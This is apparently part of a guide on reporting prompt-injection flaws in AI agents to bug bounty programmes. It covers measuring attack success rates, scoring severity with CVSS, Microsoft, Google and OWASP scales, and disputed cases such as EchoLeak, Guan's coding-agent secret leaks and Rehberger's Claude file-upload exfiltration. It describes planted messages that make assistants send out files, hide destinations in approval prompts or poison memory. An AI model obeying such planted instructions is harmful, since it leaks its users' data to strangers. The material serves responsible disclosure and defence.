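Some researchers may want to show that an attack's true success rate is above half, not just the rate they observed. One common standard is a result that an attack with a 50% success rate would match or beat less than 5% of the time. That takes nine successes in ten runs or 15 in 20. An attack with a true rate of 80% will reach nine in ten only 38% of the time, but it will reach 15 in 20 about 80% of the time, so 20 runs are a good default if each takes only a minute or two. OpenAI's rule probably doesn't require this much, since its plainest reading is that half of the attempts must succeed. The 14 successes in the example report would then be enough, although a 50% attack would do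 at least as well 6% of the time.

An attack with several steps fails more often than any one of its steps. The assistant has to follow the planted message, open the right file and send its contents out. If each step works 80% of the time once the assistant has reached it, all three succeed only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). An attack may therefore only just meet the rule even when each step usually works.

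It helps to record how far each run got. In the example, the assistant might follow the message in 18 runs, open the price list in 16 and send it out in 14. If a triager's first attempt ends with the file open but unsent, they can see that the same thing happened in two of the researcher's runs.

The researcher should fix the number of runs before starting, because stopping at a good moment can make a weak attack look strong. Suppose an attack works 30% of the time. In a fixed set of ten runs, it has a 15% chance of succeeding at least half the time. If the researcher can stop as soon as at least half the runs so far have succeeded, the chance of reaching that point within ten runs is 59%. Most of that chance comes from the first two runs, when a single success is enough.

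Choosing the best of many wordings has a similar effect. If a tester tries 20 versions of a planted message five times each, and every version works 30% of the time, there is a 46% chance that at least one will succeed four or five times. An honest tester could then report that version as working at least 80% of the time. To avoid this, the tester should use the early runs only to choose a wording, then count successes in a new set of runs.

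The report should include every run in that set, even the failed ones. Failed runs make the tally believable, and they can help with the fix because an engineer can compare one with a successful run and look for where they diverge.

Controls should alternate with the attack runs. If the tester does all the attack runs in the morning and all the controls in the afternoon, a change to the product in between could cause the whole difference in results.

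### When the model changes

The model behind a hosted product can change, so a success rate applies to a particular date as well as a particular product. The same arithmetic helps separate a real change from luck. If an attack succeeds in eight of ten runs on Monday and two of ten on Thursday, something has almost certainly changed, because a gap that large would appear only about 2% of the time by chance. If it succeeds six times on Monday and four times on Thursday, the tester has learned very little, because with ten successes in 20 runs overall, a gap at least that large would appear about two times in three even if nothing had changed.

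The tester can't identify the cause of a real drop in the attack's success rate from the drop alone. To narrow it down, the tester can add a harmless task that uses the same tools to every set of runs, such as asking the assistant to find and summarise the price list. If the harmless task also starts to fail, the model or the connector has probably changed in some general way. If only the attack fails, a specific defence is more likely, although a new model may simply be better at ignoring planted instructions.

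It's best to finish all the counted runs in one day and do a few more just before filing. If the developer offers a dated version of the model through its API, the tester can save the exact prompts and run them on that version too. That would show how one fixed model responds, but not whether the released assistant still leaks.

Triagers too should record the date, the version, the settings and the number of attempts, because "could not reproduce" means little without them. If an attack works half the time, a triager who tries it three times has a one-in-eight chance of seeing it fail every time.

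OpenAI's announcement doesn't cover attacks that met the 50% rule when reported but have stopped working by triage. It seems fairer to judge them against the version of the agent that was live when they were reported. Otherwise, the researcher could lose the reward because triage was slow, and the company might never learn whether it had fixed the flaw or only hidden it for a while. The company can make this judgement by comparing the researcher's dated logs with its own.

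### Does a low success rate mean a low risk?

An attack that works 5% of the time falls far short of OpenAI's test. But if an attacker can make 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A planted email costs almost nothing to send, and an attacker who sent one to each of 100 employees would expect about five leaks and might need only one.

The 99.4% depends on the attempts being independent, which they may not be. For example, the attack might always work on the 5% of users who have a particular setting and never on anyone else. Sending 100 messages to one user would then have only a 5% chance of success, while sending one message to each of 100 users would still produce about five victims. Looking for such a setting before filing is worthwhile, because finding it would let a triager reproduce the attack every time. Repeated attempts also give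 a spam filter or an alert user more chances to notice the attack, but an attacker can keep improving the wording long after a careful tester has stopped.

A minimum success rate for attacks limits how much testing a triager has to do. To have a better than 95% chance of seeing an attack work at least once, a triager needs only five attempts if it works half the time, but 59 if it works 5% of the time. The same numbers apply to checking the fix. If an attack used to work half the time, five failures in a row after the update are good evidence that the update made a difference. If it used to work one time in 20, the engineers need 59 failures in a row to be equally confident. A programme with a large backlog can't run that many tests by hand for every report.

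The 50% rule is a reasonable way to decide which reports to accept, but it's a poor measure of danger. If a company uses it to reject a report of an attack that works 5% of the time, users may still be at risk from that attack.

The practical case for requiring a high success rate also weakens as companies automate their checks. OpenAI's engineers already use its models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes, according to Pogorelec, and a computer can run a mail assistant 59 times overnight. Programmes could reasonably accept lower success rates from researchers who supply a script that resets the test bench, runs the attack a fixed number of times and counts the arrivals at the server.

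A researcher whose attack rarely works can also look for a part of the flaw that happens every time. In the mail assistant, the model might obey the planted message only one time in 20, while the approval prompt that the maker promised never appears. The researcher can show that the prompt is missing by acting as the user and asking the assistant to send an invented file to an outside address. If no prompt appears in ten attempts, a triager can quickly confirm the flaw and an engineer can quickly check the fix. The one-in-20 result then shows that a stranger can exploit the missing prompt too. The maker might answer that a user who asks to send a file has already approved it, so this test works best where the documentation promises a prompt before anything leaves the organisation, whoever asked for it.

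## How severity is set: user confirmation and lasting harm

After reproducing a leak, a triager rates its severity. The rating affects how soon engineers fix the flaw and often how much the researcher earns. Most scales give a lot of weight to whether the victim must act for the attack to work, and much less to whether the harm continues after the session ends, even though an agent with memory can keep leaking data for weeks.

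### Whether the victim has to act

Microsoft's severity table for AI systems covers flaws that let an attacker use a planted instruction to take another user's data or perform privileged actions as that user. Microsoft rates such a flaw Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and Important if the attack needs one or more clicks from the victim. Its staff use the table as a guideline and also consider how easy the attack is.

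Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* counts injecting text into a prompt as a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes what the model does. Severity then depends on how the product uses the manipulated response, and is higher if other users see the response or if it is used in decisions that affect them.

The distinction between no clicks and one click was already common in web security. On Microsoft's scale for online services, one example of a Critical flaw is a malicious script that can steal a user's session tokens "with no victim interaction". The same theft without that condition is an example of an Important flaw. Severity also depends on the data. Payment data, customer data and active sales plans are in the highest class, while business account data and confidential source code are one class lower. A price list could arguably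 go in either class. A tester should therefore plant invented data of the most sensitive kind the agent can actually reach, and name that kind in the report.

Google instead asks whether sensitive data leaked without the user's approval. Suppose the victim clicks a link in an email, and the click makes the mail assistant send out the price list. Microsoft would count the click, even though the victim didn't know it would send the price list. Under Google's wording, the data still leaked without approval, because the victim agreed only to open a link.

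CVSS turns the need for interaction into a number. Take a flaw that exposes a lot of confidential data and does nothing else, and that anyone on the internet can exploit without an account. In version 3.1, its score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times 0.56 = 3.60$$

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times U$$

The 0.56 stands for a high loss of confidentiality. The three numbers after 8.22 stand for an attack over a network, low complexity and no need for privileges. U is 0.85 if no user has to act and 0.62 if one does, so exploitability is 3.89 or 2.84. The flaw scores 7.5 without user interaction and 6.5 with it. That difference changes its rating from High to Medium, because NVD, the US government's National Vulnerability Database, rates scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as High and from 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium.

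The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS) version 4.0 (2023), maintained by the non-profit FIRST, distinguishes two kinds of user interaction. It classes interaction as Passive if it is limited and involuntary, such as viewing a web page that an attacker has altered. Interaction is Active if the victim has to take a specific, conscious step, such as accepting a prompt or a security warning.

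This helps with scoring ordinary use of the agent, which is part of almost every agent attack. In the mail-assistant test, the victim asks for a summary of the morning's mail. That is probably Passive interaction, since the victim has to use the assistant but can't know that a planted message is in the inbox. Version 3.1 offers only "none" and "required". If a triager counts the request for a summary as required interaction, the automatic leak drops to 6.5, the same score as a leak that the victim approved. It seems better to treat ordinary use of the agent as no interaction in version 3.1, and to note that choice next to the score.

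Approval by a second model, as in Claude Code's auto mode, doesn't count as user interaction, because FIRST's metric covers only human users. A triager could instead rate the attack as more complex, which FIRST allows when the attacker has to get past a built-in defence. CVSS 4.0 also has a metric, Attack Requirements, for attacks that may have to be launched several times against one target. It suits planted instructions that work only some of the time.

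### Whether the harm lasts

Harm from an agent can outlast the session. A company can cancel a leaked access token within minutes, but it can't make a leaked salary secret again. An instruction planted in the agent's memory is easy to delete once somebody finds it, but until then it may cause a new leak in every session.

Google is unusual in giving lasting changes their own category, context manipulation. *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* describes it as persistent manipulation of an AI environment "without significant user interaction", so whether the victim has to act matters here too. Google caps rewards in this category at $5,000, according to Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*, compared with $15,000 for theft of sensitive data and $20,000 for harmful actions in its flagship products. In one such action, described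 in heise's *Google*, a manipulated calendar entry makes the assistant open a victim's smart shutters.

The low cap makes some sense if Google sees a stored instruction as a first step that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Once the instruction causes a theft, the report also fits the better-paid category, and SecurityWeek reports that Google's panel pays the highest reward possible across its tables. A researcher who plants a lasting instruction should therefore also show it leaking made-up data in a later session.

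Microsoft's AI severity scale has no category for lasting harm, and poisoning an agent's memory falls between two of its categories. Inference manipulation covers a model's response to individual requests, while model manipulation covers tampering during training. A poisoned memory affects many later requests without changing the model. A triager would most likely treat it as inference manipulation and rate the resulting leak, so an attack that leaks data once would get the same rating as one that leaks data every day.

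CVSS 4.0 has a metric called Recovery, but it can't change the score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists it among the supplemental metrics, which only add context. Recovery also fits agents poorly, because Rapid7 (2023) describes it as a system's ability to resume performance and availability after an attack, with the possible values Automatic, User and Irrecoverable. A mail assistant that has leaked every file in its store may still work perfectly, so the natural value for that leak could be Automatic.

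The base score can reflect part of the harm through integrity, the CVSS term for whether an attacker can alter data. Changing an agent's memory is a loss of integrity. If the flaw in the calculation above also lets the attacker alter the memory slightly, its score rises from 7.5 to 8.2. If the triager considers the alteration serious, the score rises to 9.1, which is Critical. The score depends on how much the attacker can alter, not on how long the alteration lasts, so a false memory that disappears at midnight gets the same score as one that stays for a year.

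### Five versions of the same flaw

The mail assistant example shows how much these choices matter. In each version below, a stranger sends a message to try to get the price list out of the victim's document store. The Microsoft and Google columns assume the assistant is the company's own product (a flagship product, in Google's case). The CVSS column uses version 3.1, counts the loss of the price list as a high loss of confidentiality, and doesn't count the request for a summary as user interaction.

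| Version of the flaw | Microsoft | Google | CVSS 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends the price list automatically | Critical | Data theft, up to $15,000 | 7.5 (High) |
| It sends the list after a prompt that names the file and the destination | Important | Probably outside the category, since the user approved | 6.5 (Medium) |
| It sends the list after a prompt that hides the destination | Important | No clear answer | 6.5 (Medium) |
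| It stores an instruction that leaks the list in later sessions | Critical, with no answer on how long the harm lasts | Data theft, up to $15,000; context manipulation, up to $5,000, if the report shows only the stored instruction | 8.2 (High) or 9.1 (Critical), with no answer on how long the harm lasts |
| It writes a draft to the attacker containing the list, but doesn't send it | No clear answer | No clear answer | 5.3 (Medium), or 0.0 if the draft doesn't count as harm |

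The ratings for the version with the clear approval are probably too high. The assistant asked for approval, as its maker had promised, so a company could reasonably give no rating at all.

Microsoft's table and CVSS 3.1 give the same result whether or not the prompt hides the destination, because both record only that the victim acted. The result is less clear under Google's wording, because a triager would have to decide whether a victim who agreed to "open a web page" had approved a leak.

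The researcher has to supply the information about the stored instruction that the scales leave out. The report should state how many later sessions leaked data, whether the instruction survived a restart and the deletion of the original message, whether the user can see it in the settings, and how to remove it. Mindgard reported an attack on Google's Antigravity that survived even a reinstallation, so users who reinstalled to get rid of it would still have been exposed.

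The draft is the hardest to rate because nothing has left the mailbox. Microsoft's nearest entry covers attackers who influence the model's output, and the severity depends on how the product uses that output. Google might treat the draft as an unwanted change to the victim's data. That would put it in the category with the $20,000 maximum, which ranks above data theft, though a harmless draft would surely earn far less. In CVSS, the draft scores 5.3 if it counts as a small loss of integrity.

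FIRST advises analysts to count only outcomes that they are confident an attacker can achieve, so the draft shouldn't be scored as if the victim had sent it. A researcher who believes victims would send it needs to show why. For example, the assistant might add the attacker's address to an ordinary reply that the victim had asked for. That would be a leak that requires user interaction, which scores 6.5.

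### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

Two real leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, seem to show how much a severity score drops when an attack needs a single click from the victim. EchoLeak was a zero-click attack, meaning the victim didn't have to do anything, and the record Microsoft filed for it, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, gives it a score of 9.3. SearchLeak needed one click, and Microsoft's advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), gives it 6.5.

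| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2025-32711 | CVE-2026-42824 |
| Published | 11 June 2025 | 4 June 2026 |
| User interaction | None | Required |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| CVSS 3.1 base score | 9.3 (Critical) | 6.5 (Medium) |

EchoLeak scored 9.3 and SearchLeak 6.5, but the click that SearchLeak needs accounts for only about one of the 2.8 points between them. If EchoLeak had also needed a click, it would have scored 8.2. Most of the gap comes from two other judgements. Microsoft recorded a small loss of integrity for EchoLeak and none for SearchLeak. It also recorded a change of scope for EchoLeak but not for SearchLeak, which in CVSS 3.1 means that the attack affects something beyond the vulnerable component. Removing the loss of integrity lowers EchoLeak's score from 9.3 to 8.6,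 removing the change of scope lowers it to 7.5, and adding the click lowers it to 6.5.

Neither of those judgements is clear-cut. Microsoft's public descriptions of the two flaws are almost identical. Analysts at the US database agreed with Microsoft that EchoLeak needed no interaction, but they found no change of scope and no loss of integrity, so they scored it 7.5. That is 1.8 points below Microsoft's score, a bigger difference than requiring a click would make. Version 4.0 dropped Scope and has separate metrics for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems. This should make the reasoning easier to see, but analysts still have to decide whether the user's files count as part of Copilot or as a separate system.

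Microsoft also labelled SearchLeak Critical, although the AI table rates a theft that needs a click as Important and the CVSS score of 6.5 is only Medium. The advisory doesn't explain the label. Microsoft may have given more weight to the data, since its scale for online services treats exposure of another customer's sensitive data as Critical in some cases. It may also have thought the attack was very easy. The label shows that an attack that needs one click can be rated higher than Important.

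### Approvals by habit

A vulnerability is rated lower when the victim has to act, because the victim might not. In *All you need is exploit maturity*, a blog post about a preview of CVSS 4.0, Finite State explains that a company can reduce attacks that need Active interaction by training and warning its users. But this only helps if the user can see that something is wrong and is still paying attention.

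Training won't help users if the prompt hides the destination. Suppose the mail assistant asks "Open a web page to finish this task?", and the address, which the user can't see, contains the price list. Even an expert has no reason to refuse. Finite State describes Passive interaction as activity that a savvy user couldn't spot and avoid, which fits this case well. FIRST's examples put accepting a prompt under Active, but its definition of Active mainly concerns conscious interaction with the attacker's payload, and this user doesn't know there is a payload. Passive therefore seems the better choice. On scales with only two options, an approval should probably count as no approval if the prompt doesn't show what data is leaving or where it is going.

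Severity is harder to set when the prompt is honest but users approve it without reading. There are good reasons to let the approval lower the rating anyway. Different triagers should reach the same score for the same vulnerability, and they can't measure how closely each user reads. Vendors would also have less reason to build clear prompts if those prompts never lowered a rating.

But users get into the habit of approving requests when an assistant asks for permission forty times a day, nearly always for something harmless. An attacker can also time the request to appear during a real task, when the user expects to approve something. Even careful users offer little protection if the attacker can send the same message to a whole company. In CVSS 3.1, the score is 6.5 regardless of how many users approve.

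Better evidence on confirmation prompts would help, and vendors are best placed to collect it. Invariant Labs argued that many Claude Desktop users choose "Always Allow", but it didn't measure how many. A vendor can check how often users refuse a prompt and how long they take to approve one. It could also occasionally show volunteers a harmless request that they ought to refuse. If almost everyone approves those requests too, the prompt offers little protection.

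A researcher can't see those logs but can count how often the assistant asks for approval during an hour of ordinary work on the test bench. Screenshots can show whether the harmful request looks different from the rest. The report might state, for example, that the user saw 23 prompts with the same wording and that approving the 24th leaked the file.

A confirmation prompt should lower the severity rating if it appears rarely and names the file and its destination. If the same prompt appears all day, it's probably fairest to keep the lower rating for consistency, but to fix the flaw as quickly as one that leaks data without confirmation, unless the vendor can show that users do refuse.

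"Always Allow" is a separate case because the user doesn't have to click again during the attack. FIRST tells analysts to score a system as if it were already in whatever configuration the attack needs. On that reading, a leak that occurs after the user has chosen "Always Allow" needs no user interaction. The vendor may still argue that the user accepted the risk, but that would be a reason to reject the report, not to lower its score.

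### Scoring schemes made for agents

OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of common security risks, has drafted a scale for agents called AIVSS. OWASP's reasoning is that the same flaw does more damage in an agent that can plan, use tools and remember. Version 0.8 starts from a CVSS 4.0 base score, B, and adds part of the distance between that score and 10:

$$\text{AIVSS} = \left(B + (10 - B) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T\right) \times M$$

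F is the sum of the scores for ten characteristics of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. Two of them, autonomy and persistence, correspond to the questions about confirmation and lasting harm respectively. Autonomy is 0 if a human always approves actions and 1 if the agent can act alone in important systems. Persistence is 0 for an agent with no memory, 0.5 for memory that lasts one session and 1 for long-term memory. The other characteristics include the power of the agent's tools and how much its behaviour varies.

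T depends on the evidence. It is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working proof of concept exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M lowers the result if the product has effective defences. It ranges from 1 for weak or missing defences to 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's worked examples of lasting harm, a disgruntled employee plants false material in the document store that a company's public-relations agent relies on, and the agent then leaks internal information. The CVSS base score is 5.8 (Medium). The ten characteristics add up to 7.5 and T is 0.97, so the final score is 8.9 (High).

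Most of that increase comes from characteristics other than the memory that makes harm last. If the agent's memory lasted only one session and everything else stayed the same, the score would still be 8.7. With no memory, it would be 8.4. Each characteristic can add at most a tenth of the distance to 10, so even going from no memory to permanent memory can't change a score much.

An assessor can count user confirmation in different places, and the choice affects the score. Suppose a person had to approve everything the public-relations agent published. If the assessor sets Autonomy to 0, the score falls from 8.9 to 8.4. If the assessor leaves Autonomy unchanged and treats the approval as a strong defence, the score falls to 5.9. If the attack itself depends on that approval, the CVSS base score may already be lower because of it, so the same approval step could be counted three times.

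OWASP guards against this by saying that assessors should assume defences are weak unless they can show that a defence is effective, validated and consistently enforceable. An approval step that users click through by habit wouldn't meet that standard. This rule is probably the most useful thing AIVSS adds on confirmation, because anyone who wants a confirmation prompt to count as a defence has to prove that it works.

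OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor, but M multiplies the whole result, so no flaw with strong defences can score above 6.7, even if its base score was 9.4. When assessors assume weak defences, scores bunch together near the top. The first eight worked examples have base scores from 5.8 to 9.4 and final scores from 8.9 to 10.0, so a triager ranking these eight would learn more from the base scores. OWASP acknowledges that the value of 0.67 is provisional and advises people to compare severity bands instead of decimals, but seven of the eight examples are in the same band.

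AIVSS is more helpful for deciding what to fix. If the agent's characteristics add more to the score than the flaw does, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for example by limiting its tools, shortening its memory or adding human oversight. That is sensible advice for prompt injection. OWASP is also working on a version of SSVC, which replaces scores with a decision tree. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has already recorded SSVC answers for EchoLeak: no known exploitation, an attack that could be automated, and total technical impact. CVSS 4.0 also covers whether attackers can automate an attack, but as another supplemental metric that doesn't change the score.

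Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, written for the bounty platform Intigriti, argues that CVSS still suits many security flaws in AI products, including data leaks. In her example, a prompt injection makes a shop's chatbot reveal another shopper's order, which is a plain loss of confidentiality. She would use a separate scale for harmful or misleading output, based on the worst outcomes for each customer. Intigriti sells help with building such scales, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the distinction is sound. Four of the five mail-assistant versions fit CVSS reasonably well, all but the unsent draft, which has no obvious place in it.

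For now, a researcher will usually do best to give a CVSS score with its full list of metric values, because most triagers can check it. The researcher can then add two sentences on what the victim saw before the data left and what someone would have to do to stop the harm from continuing, which the score leaves out.

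## When a rating is contested or raised

Researchers and triagers often disagree about a report's severity score, and sometimes about whether it describes a vulnerability at all. Aonan Guan and Johann Rehberger both began such disputes in October 2025 and later published the companies' replies, including the first refusals. Their accounts show fairly clearly which arguments worked.

### Guan's reports on three coding agents

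Guan first reported a flaw in Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks proposed code changes for vulnerabilities. It runs in GitHub Actions, as do the two agents he tested later. An outsider could post text on GitHub that made any of the three agents reveal secrets the repository's owner had given it.

Anthropic asked whether the attack could also take more sensitive data, such as GitHub tokens, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Guan confirmed that it could. In November Anthropic raised the score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid him $100. The question was sensible because someone who steals a key to Anthropic's models can mostly just run up a bill, while someone who steals a GitHub token may be able to change the project's code. The score had little room to rise because it was already near the maximum. Guan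 published both scores without the metric values behind them, so outsiders can't tell which value Anthropic changed.

Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Google accepted their report on Gemini CLI Action, which uses its Gemini model to work on GitHub issues, and paid $1,337. That figure comes from Guan's own post of 15 April 2026, which ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces. (In hacker slang 1337 means "elite", so the exact amount probably doesn't reflect a precise judgement of severity.)

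GitHub was harder to persuade and closed the report on its Copilot agent as Informative, a HackerOne status for reports that are useful but don't call for a fix. GitHub said that this was a known issue without significant risk and that its staff couldn't reproduce it. These reasons are hard to reconcile, because GitHub could hardly be sure the flaw was the one it already knew about if it couldn't reproduce it.

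Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's own code, which contained a filter that removed secrets from the environment where the agent ran commands, and a list of what to remove. GitHub had clearly meant to keep those secrets from the agent, but the attack obtained them anyway. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026.

GitHub's final reply still called the leak a "previously identified architectural limitation" and described the $500 payment as a thank-you for a thoughtful submission. Guan's evidence got the report reopened and paid, but he doesn't report that GitHub ever raised its severity rating. GitHub has since restructured its bounty, as Hale reported in July, so $500 is a poor guide to what it would pay now.

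| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the victim have to act? | No | No | Yes, by assigning the attacker's issue to Copilot |
| First response | Asked about more sensitive tokens | Accepted the report | Closed it as known and not reproducible |
| Evidence that Guan added | The attack could take GitHub tokens | None that he mentions | The product contained a filter meant to stop the leak |
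| Outcome | Score raised from 9.3 to 9.4 | Accepted as valid | Reopened, then resolved as a known limitation |
| Payment | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |

### Why a score of 9.4 can earn $100

Severity doesn't explain these payments. Guan earned less for the Anthropic flaw than for the GitHub flaw, even though Anthropic rated its flaw Critical and only the GitHub flaw required the victim to do something.

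A CVSS score reflects only the flaw, while a payment also depends on how much the company values the product, whether it learned anything new, and what it plans to change. HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards* treat scores and payments separately. They advise programmes to start with a scale such as CVSS and add to it when the score understates the effect on the business. In a standard on exposed records, they also allow a company to accept a risk and leave it unfixed, whatever its severity.

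Two of Anthropic's current rules are consistent with Guan's $100 award. One pays $100 for reports that lead to a documentation change, and the other treats most flaws in GitHub Actions as non-core. Anthropic did add security considerations to the tool's documentation after Guan's report, but it also changed the product by blocking one of the agent's tools, so the documentation rule is an imperfect fit. The rules also date from May 2026, six months after the payment, and Anthropic judges earlier reports under the policy in force at the time, so the current rules don't prove why it paid that amount.

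Anthropic told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". A small payment makes more sense if Anthropic saw the report as describing a limit it had never promised to remove. But it's odd to combine that position with a Critical rating. The rating suggests that users should act quickly on a problem that Anthropic's statement suggests they should have expected.

The number of exposed projects may matter too. By default, GitHub Actions withholds secrets from jobs that start when a stranger proposes a change from their own copy of a project, but Guan notes that some owners override this. CVSS scores are calculated as if the configuration the attack needs is in place, so the 9.4 score applies to an exposed project, however rare such projects are. A company that thought they were rare could reasonably pay less without lowering the score.

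Even so, $100 seems low for a report that led Anthropic to change its code and documentation. A researcher who receives $100 for a Critical flaw has little reason to spend a week looking for the next one. Anthropic could at least have explained how it chose the amount.

It's best to contest the rating and the payment separately. A higher score won't raise the payment if the programme pays a fixed $100 for that kind of report, and a complaint about money should cite the programme's reward table. Hacker101's *How and When to Ask for More Help*, part of HackerOne's training material, suggests checking whether the amount matches the policy and whether both sides already agree on the severity before asking for a change to either.

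### Rehberger's report on Claude's file uploads

Rehberger's dispute was about which kind of flaw he had found. Claude can run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic had recently allowed that code to make network requests. The default setting, "Package managers only", limited requests to a short list of addresses, which included Anthropic's own API. Rehberger explains in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* that a planted instruction could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account.

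Rehberger reported this through HackerOne on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it considered this a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed because the data got out through the default network setting, and a user could easily assume from the setting's name that it was safe. On 30 October he updated his post to say Anthropic had confirmed that data exfiltration flaws like this one are in scope and that it shouldn't have closed the report. Rehberger attributed the mistake to a "process hiccup" that Anthropic would work on.

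Rehberger doesn't mention any new test between the two decisions. The attack was the same, and only its classification changed. His post was already public when he added the update, so publicity may have hurried the decision, but his argument was also sound. Anthropic could fix the sandbox to let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's own account, without making the model better at resisting planted text.

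Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that Claude could be tricked into sending data to outsiders, and had advised users to watch it and stop it if necessary, but the flaw was still in scope. The case is a useful precedent for researchers when a triager replies that the documentation covers the risk. The May 2026 policy still doesn't specify whether exfiltration flaws are in scope, so anyone reporting a similar leak to Anthropic should cite its October 2025 statement near the top of the report, although the company may not feel bound by it.

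### Building an appeal

An appeal should answer the reason the triager gave. If the triager thinks the leaked data is harmless, 20 more successful runs with the same data won't help. The table matches common objections with the evidence that answers them. Its scores use CVSS 3.1 and assume a leak that an attacker can cause over the internet without an account.

| Triager's objection | Evidence that answers it | Possible change in score |
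|---|---|---|
| The product works as designed | The written promise, and a recording of the product breaking it | None, but it may make the report valid |
| The data isn't sensitive | A run that leaks invented data of a more sensitive kind | 5.3 to 7.5 |
| The user has to click | A run in the released product without the click | 6.5 to 7.5 |
| An outsider wouldn't know enough to do this | A repeatable way to obtain the missing information, or to do without it | 5.9 to 7.5 |
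| The harm ends with the session | A leak of new canary data in a later session | 7.5 to 8.2 or 9.1, if the attack alters the agent's memory |
| We couldn't reproduce it | A script that resets the test, with the version and the log of every run | None, but it may reopen the report |

**The promise** comes first because the other evidence can raise a report's score only if the programme accepts the report as valid. Guan had to work out GitHub's intention from the product's code, which takes skill and which some products' terms may forbid. For the mail assistant, the documentation is enough because the maker promises there that nothing will leave the organisation without approval.

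To show that an attack can expose more sensitive data, the tester can add an invented passport number to the victim's store, or an access token that opens only an empty test account. HackerOne's standards call for a Critical rating, whatever the CVSS score, if an attacker without special privileges can directly obtain sensitive personal data, such as passport numbers, about multiple users. The attack must also work over the internet against a substantial part of the user base. A leak from one mailbox doesn't show that these conditions are met. Adding a second test victim, with another invented passport number and the same planted message, makes a stronger case without exposing anyone's real data.

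Two of the agents Guan tested started automatically when somebody posted on GitHub, so the victim had nothing to click. The mail assistant might have a similar feature, such as a summary it prepares every morning. If that summary also triggers the leak, the victim doesn't have to ask for one. The tester should use a feature the company offers, because a home-made script that requests the summary doesn't show that the product can leak data without a click.

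Under a HackerOne standard, programmes should rate the complexity of an attack as high if it depends on a hard-to-guess record number, unless the report shows a reliable, repeatable way to get that number. The same reasoning works for agents. If a triager objects that no stranger would know the name of the price list, the researcher can answer with a run in which the planted message doesn't contain the name and the assistant finds the file by itself.

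Evidence of lasting harm helps, but it doesn't guarantee a reward. Mindgard had shown that its attack on Antigravity survived a reinstallation. After Google reopened the report, it passed the problem to the product team. Google initially thought the flaw was not severe enough for a reward, but left the final decision to its rewards panel.

**A cleaner reproduction.** Rehberger's attack worked on his first try, before he had started recording, and then failed for quite a while. A triager who tried that first version would probably have seen only failures. Rehberger later got the attack working again, and his post includes a video of the full attack.

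New tests run to support an appeal have to stop at the same limits as the original tests. If a triager asks whether the vulnerability exposes other data, that doesn't give the researcher permission to open a real customer's file.

### Asking the platform to step in

If the programme won't change its decision, a researcher on HackerOne can request mediation. The two main grounds listed in HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation* are that the decision is inconsistent with broad industry standards and that the programme broke a commitment on its own page, for example by removing a product from scope because of the report.

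To request mediation from HackerOne, the researcher must have a positive "signal", HackerOne's measure of the quality of their past reports. HackerOne rejects requests about reports that closed more than three months ago, and it doesn't mediate for some smaller programmes that it doesn't manage. A newcomer with one good finding may therefore be unable to appeal to anyone outside the programme.

A good request states the disagreement, cites the rule, attaches the evidence and names the outcome the researcher wants. For the mail assistant, it could read: "The programme rated this leak Medium because it requires a click. The attached recording shows the leak without one. I'm asking for a new rating." HackerOne asks researchers not to paste long AI-written descriptions of possible harm.

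HackerOne then asks the programme to try to resolve the dispute within three business days. If that fails, its mediators review the report and decide how far to escalate. They mostly rely on persuasion, but if the programme uses HackerOne's triage service, they can ask the triagers to correct the report. HackerOne can also pay the researcher from its Make It Right Fund when it believes a programme handled a report incorrectly, though the severity rating may stay unchanged.

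Writing to another department is unlikely to work. GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)* tells researchers to continue on the original report or request mediation, because staff in other departments can't override a triage decision.

### When to refuse, and when to open a new report

Triagers can prevent some appeals by asking a question before they close a report. Anthropic asked Guan about tokens and got an answer it could use. Google closed Mindgard's report without first asking which review setting Mindgard had used. It reopened the report the same day, after Mindgard objected, and asked about the setting four days later. Mindgard replied that the attack worked even in the strictest setting.

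HackerOne's *Navigating Hacker Mediations* advises companies to give specific technical reasons whenever they close a report. For the mail assistant, a triager might write that they ran the attached script ten times on the stated build, with approval switched on, and saw the approval prompt every time. They could add that a recording of a run without that prompt would change the decision. The researcher would then know what evidence to look for, or that there was no point in continuing.

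The triager should refuse an appeal if the new material doesn't affect the reason for the decision. A longer list of things an attacker might do isn't evidence, and neither is a run in which the tester switched off the protection in question. HackerOne likewise treats a report on an ordinary app as invalid if the attack works only after someone disables the app's check on its server's certificate. The triager should also refuse an appeal if the user gave informed consent to the exact effect, or if the attacker could already read the data.

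An appeal is harder to judge when it relies on a step the rules forbade, such as logging in with a stranger's token. The company has to fix whatever that step revealed, but it shouldn't pay more because of it, since that would give other researchers a good reason to break the rules too.

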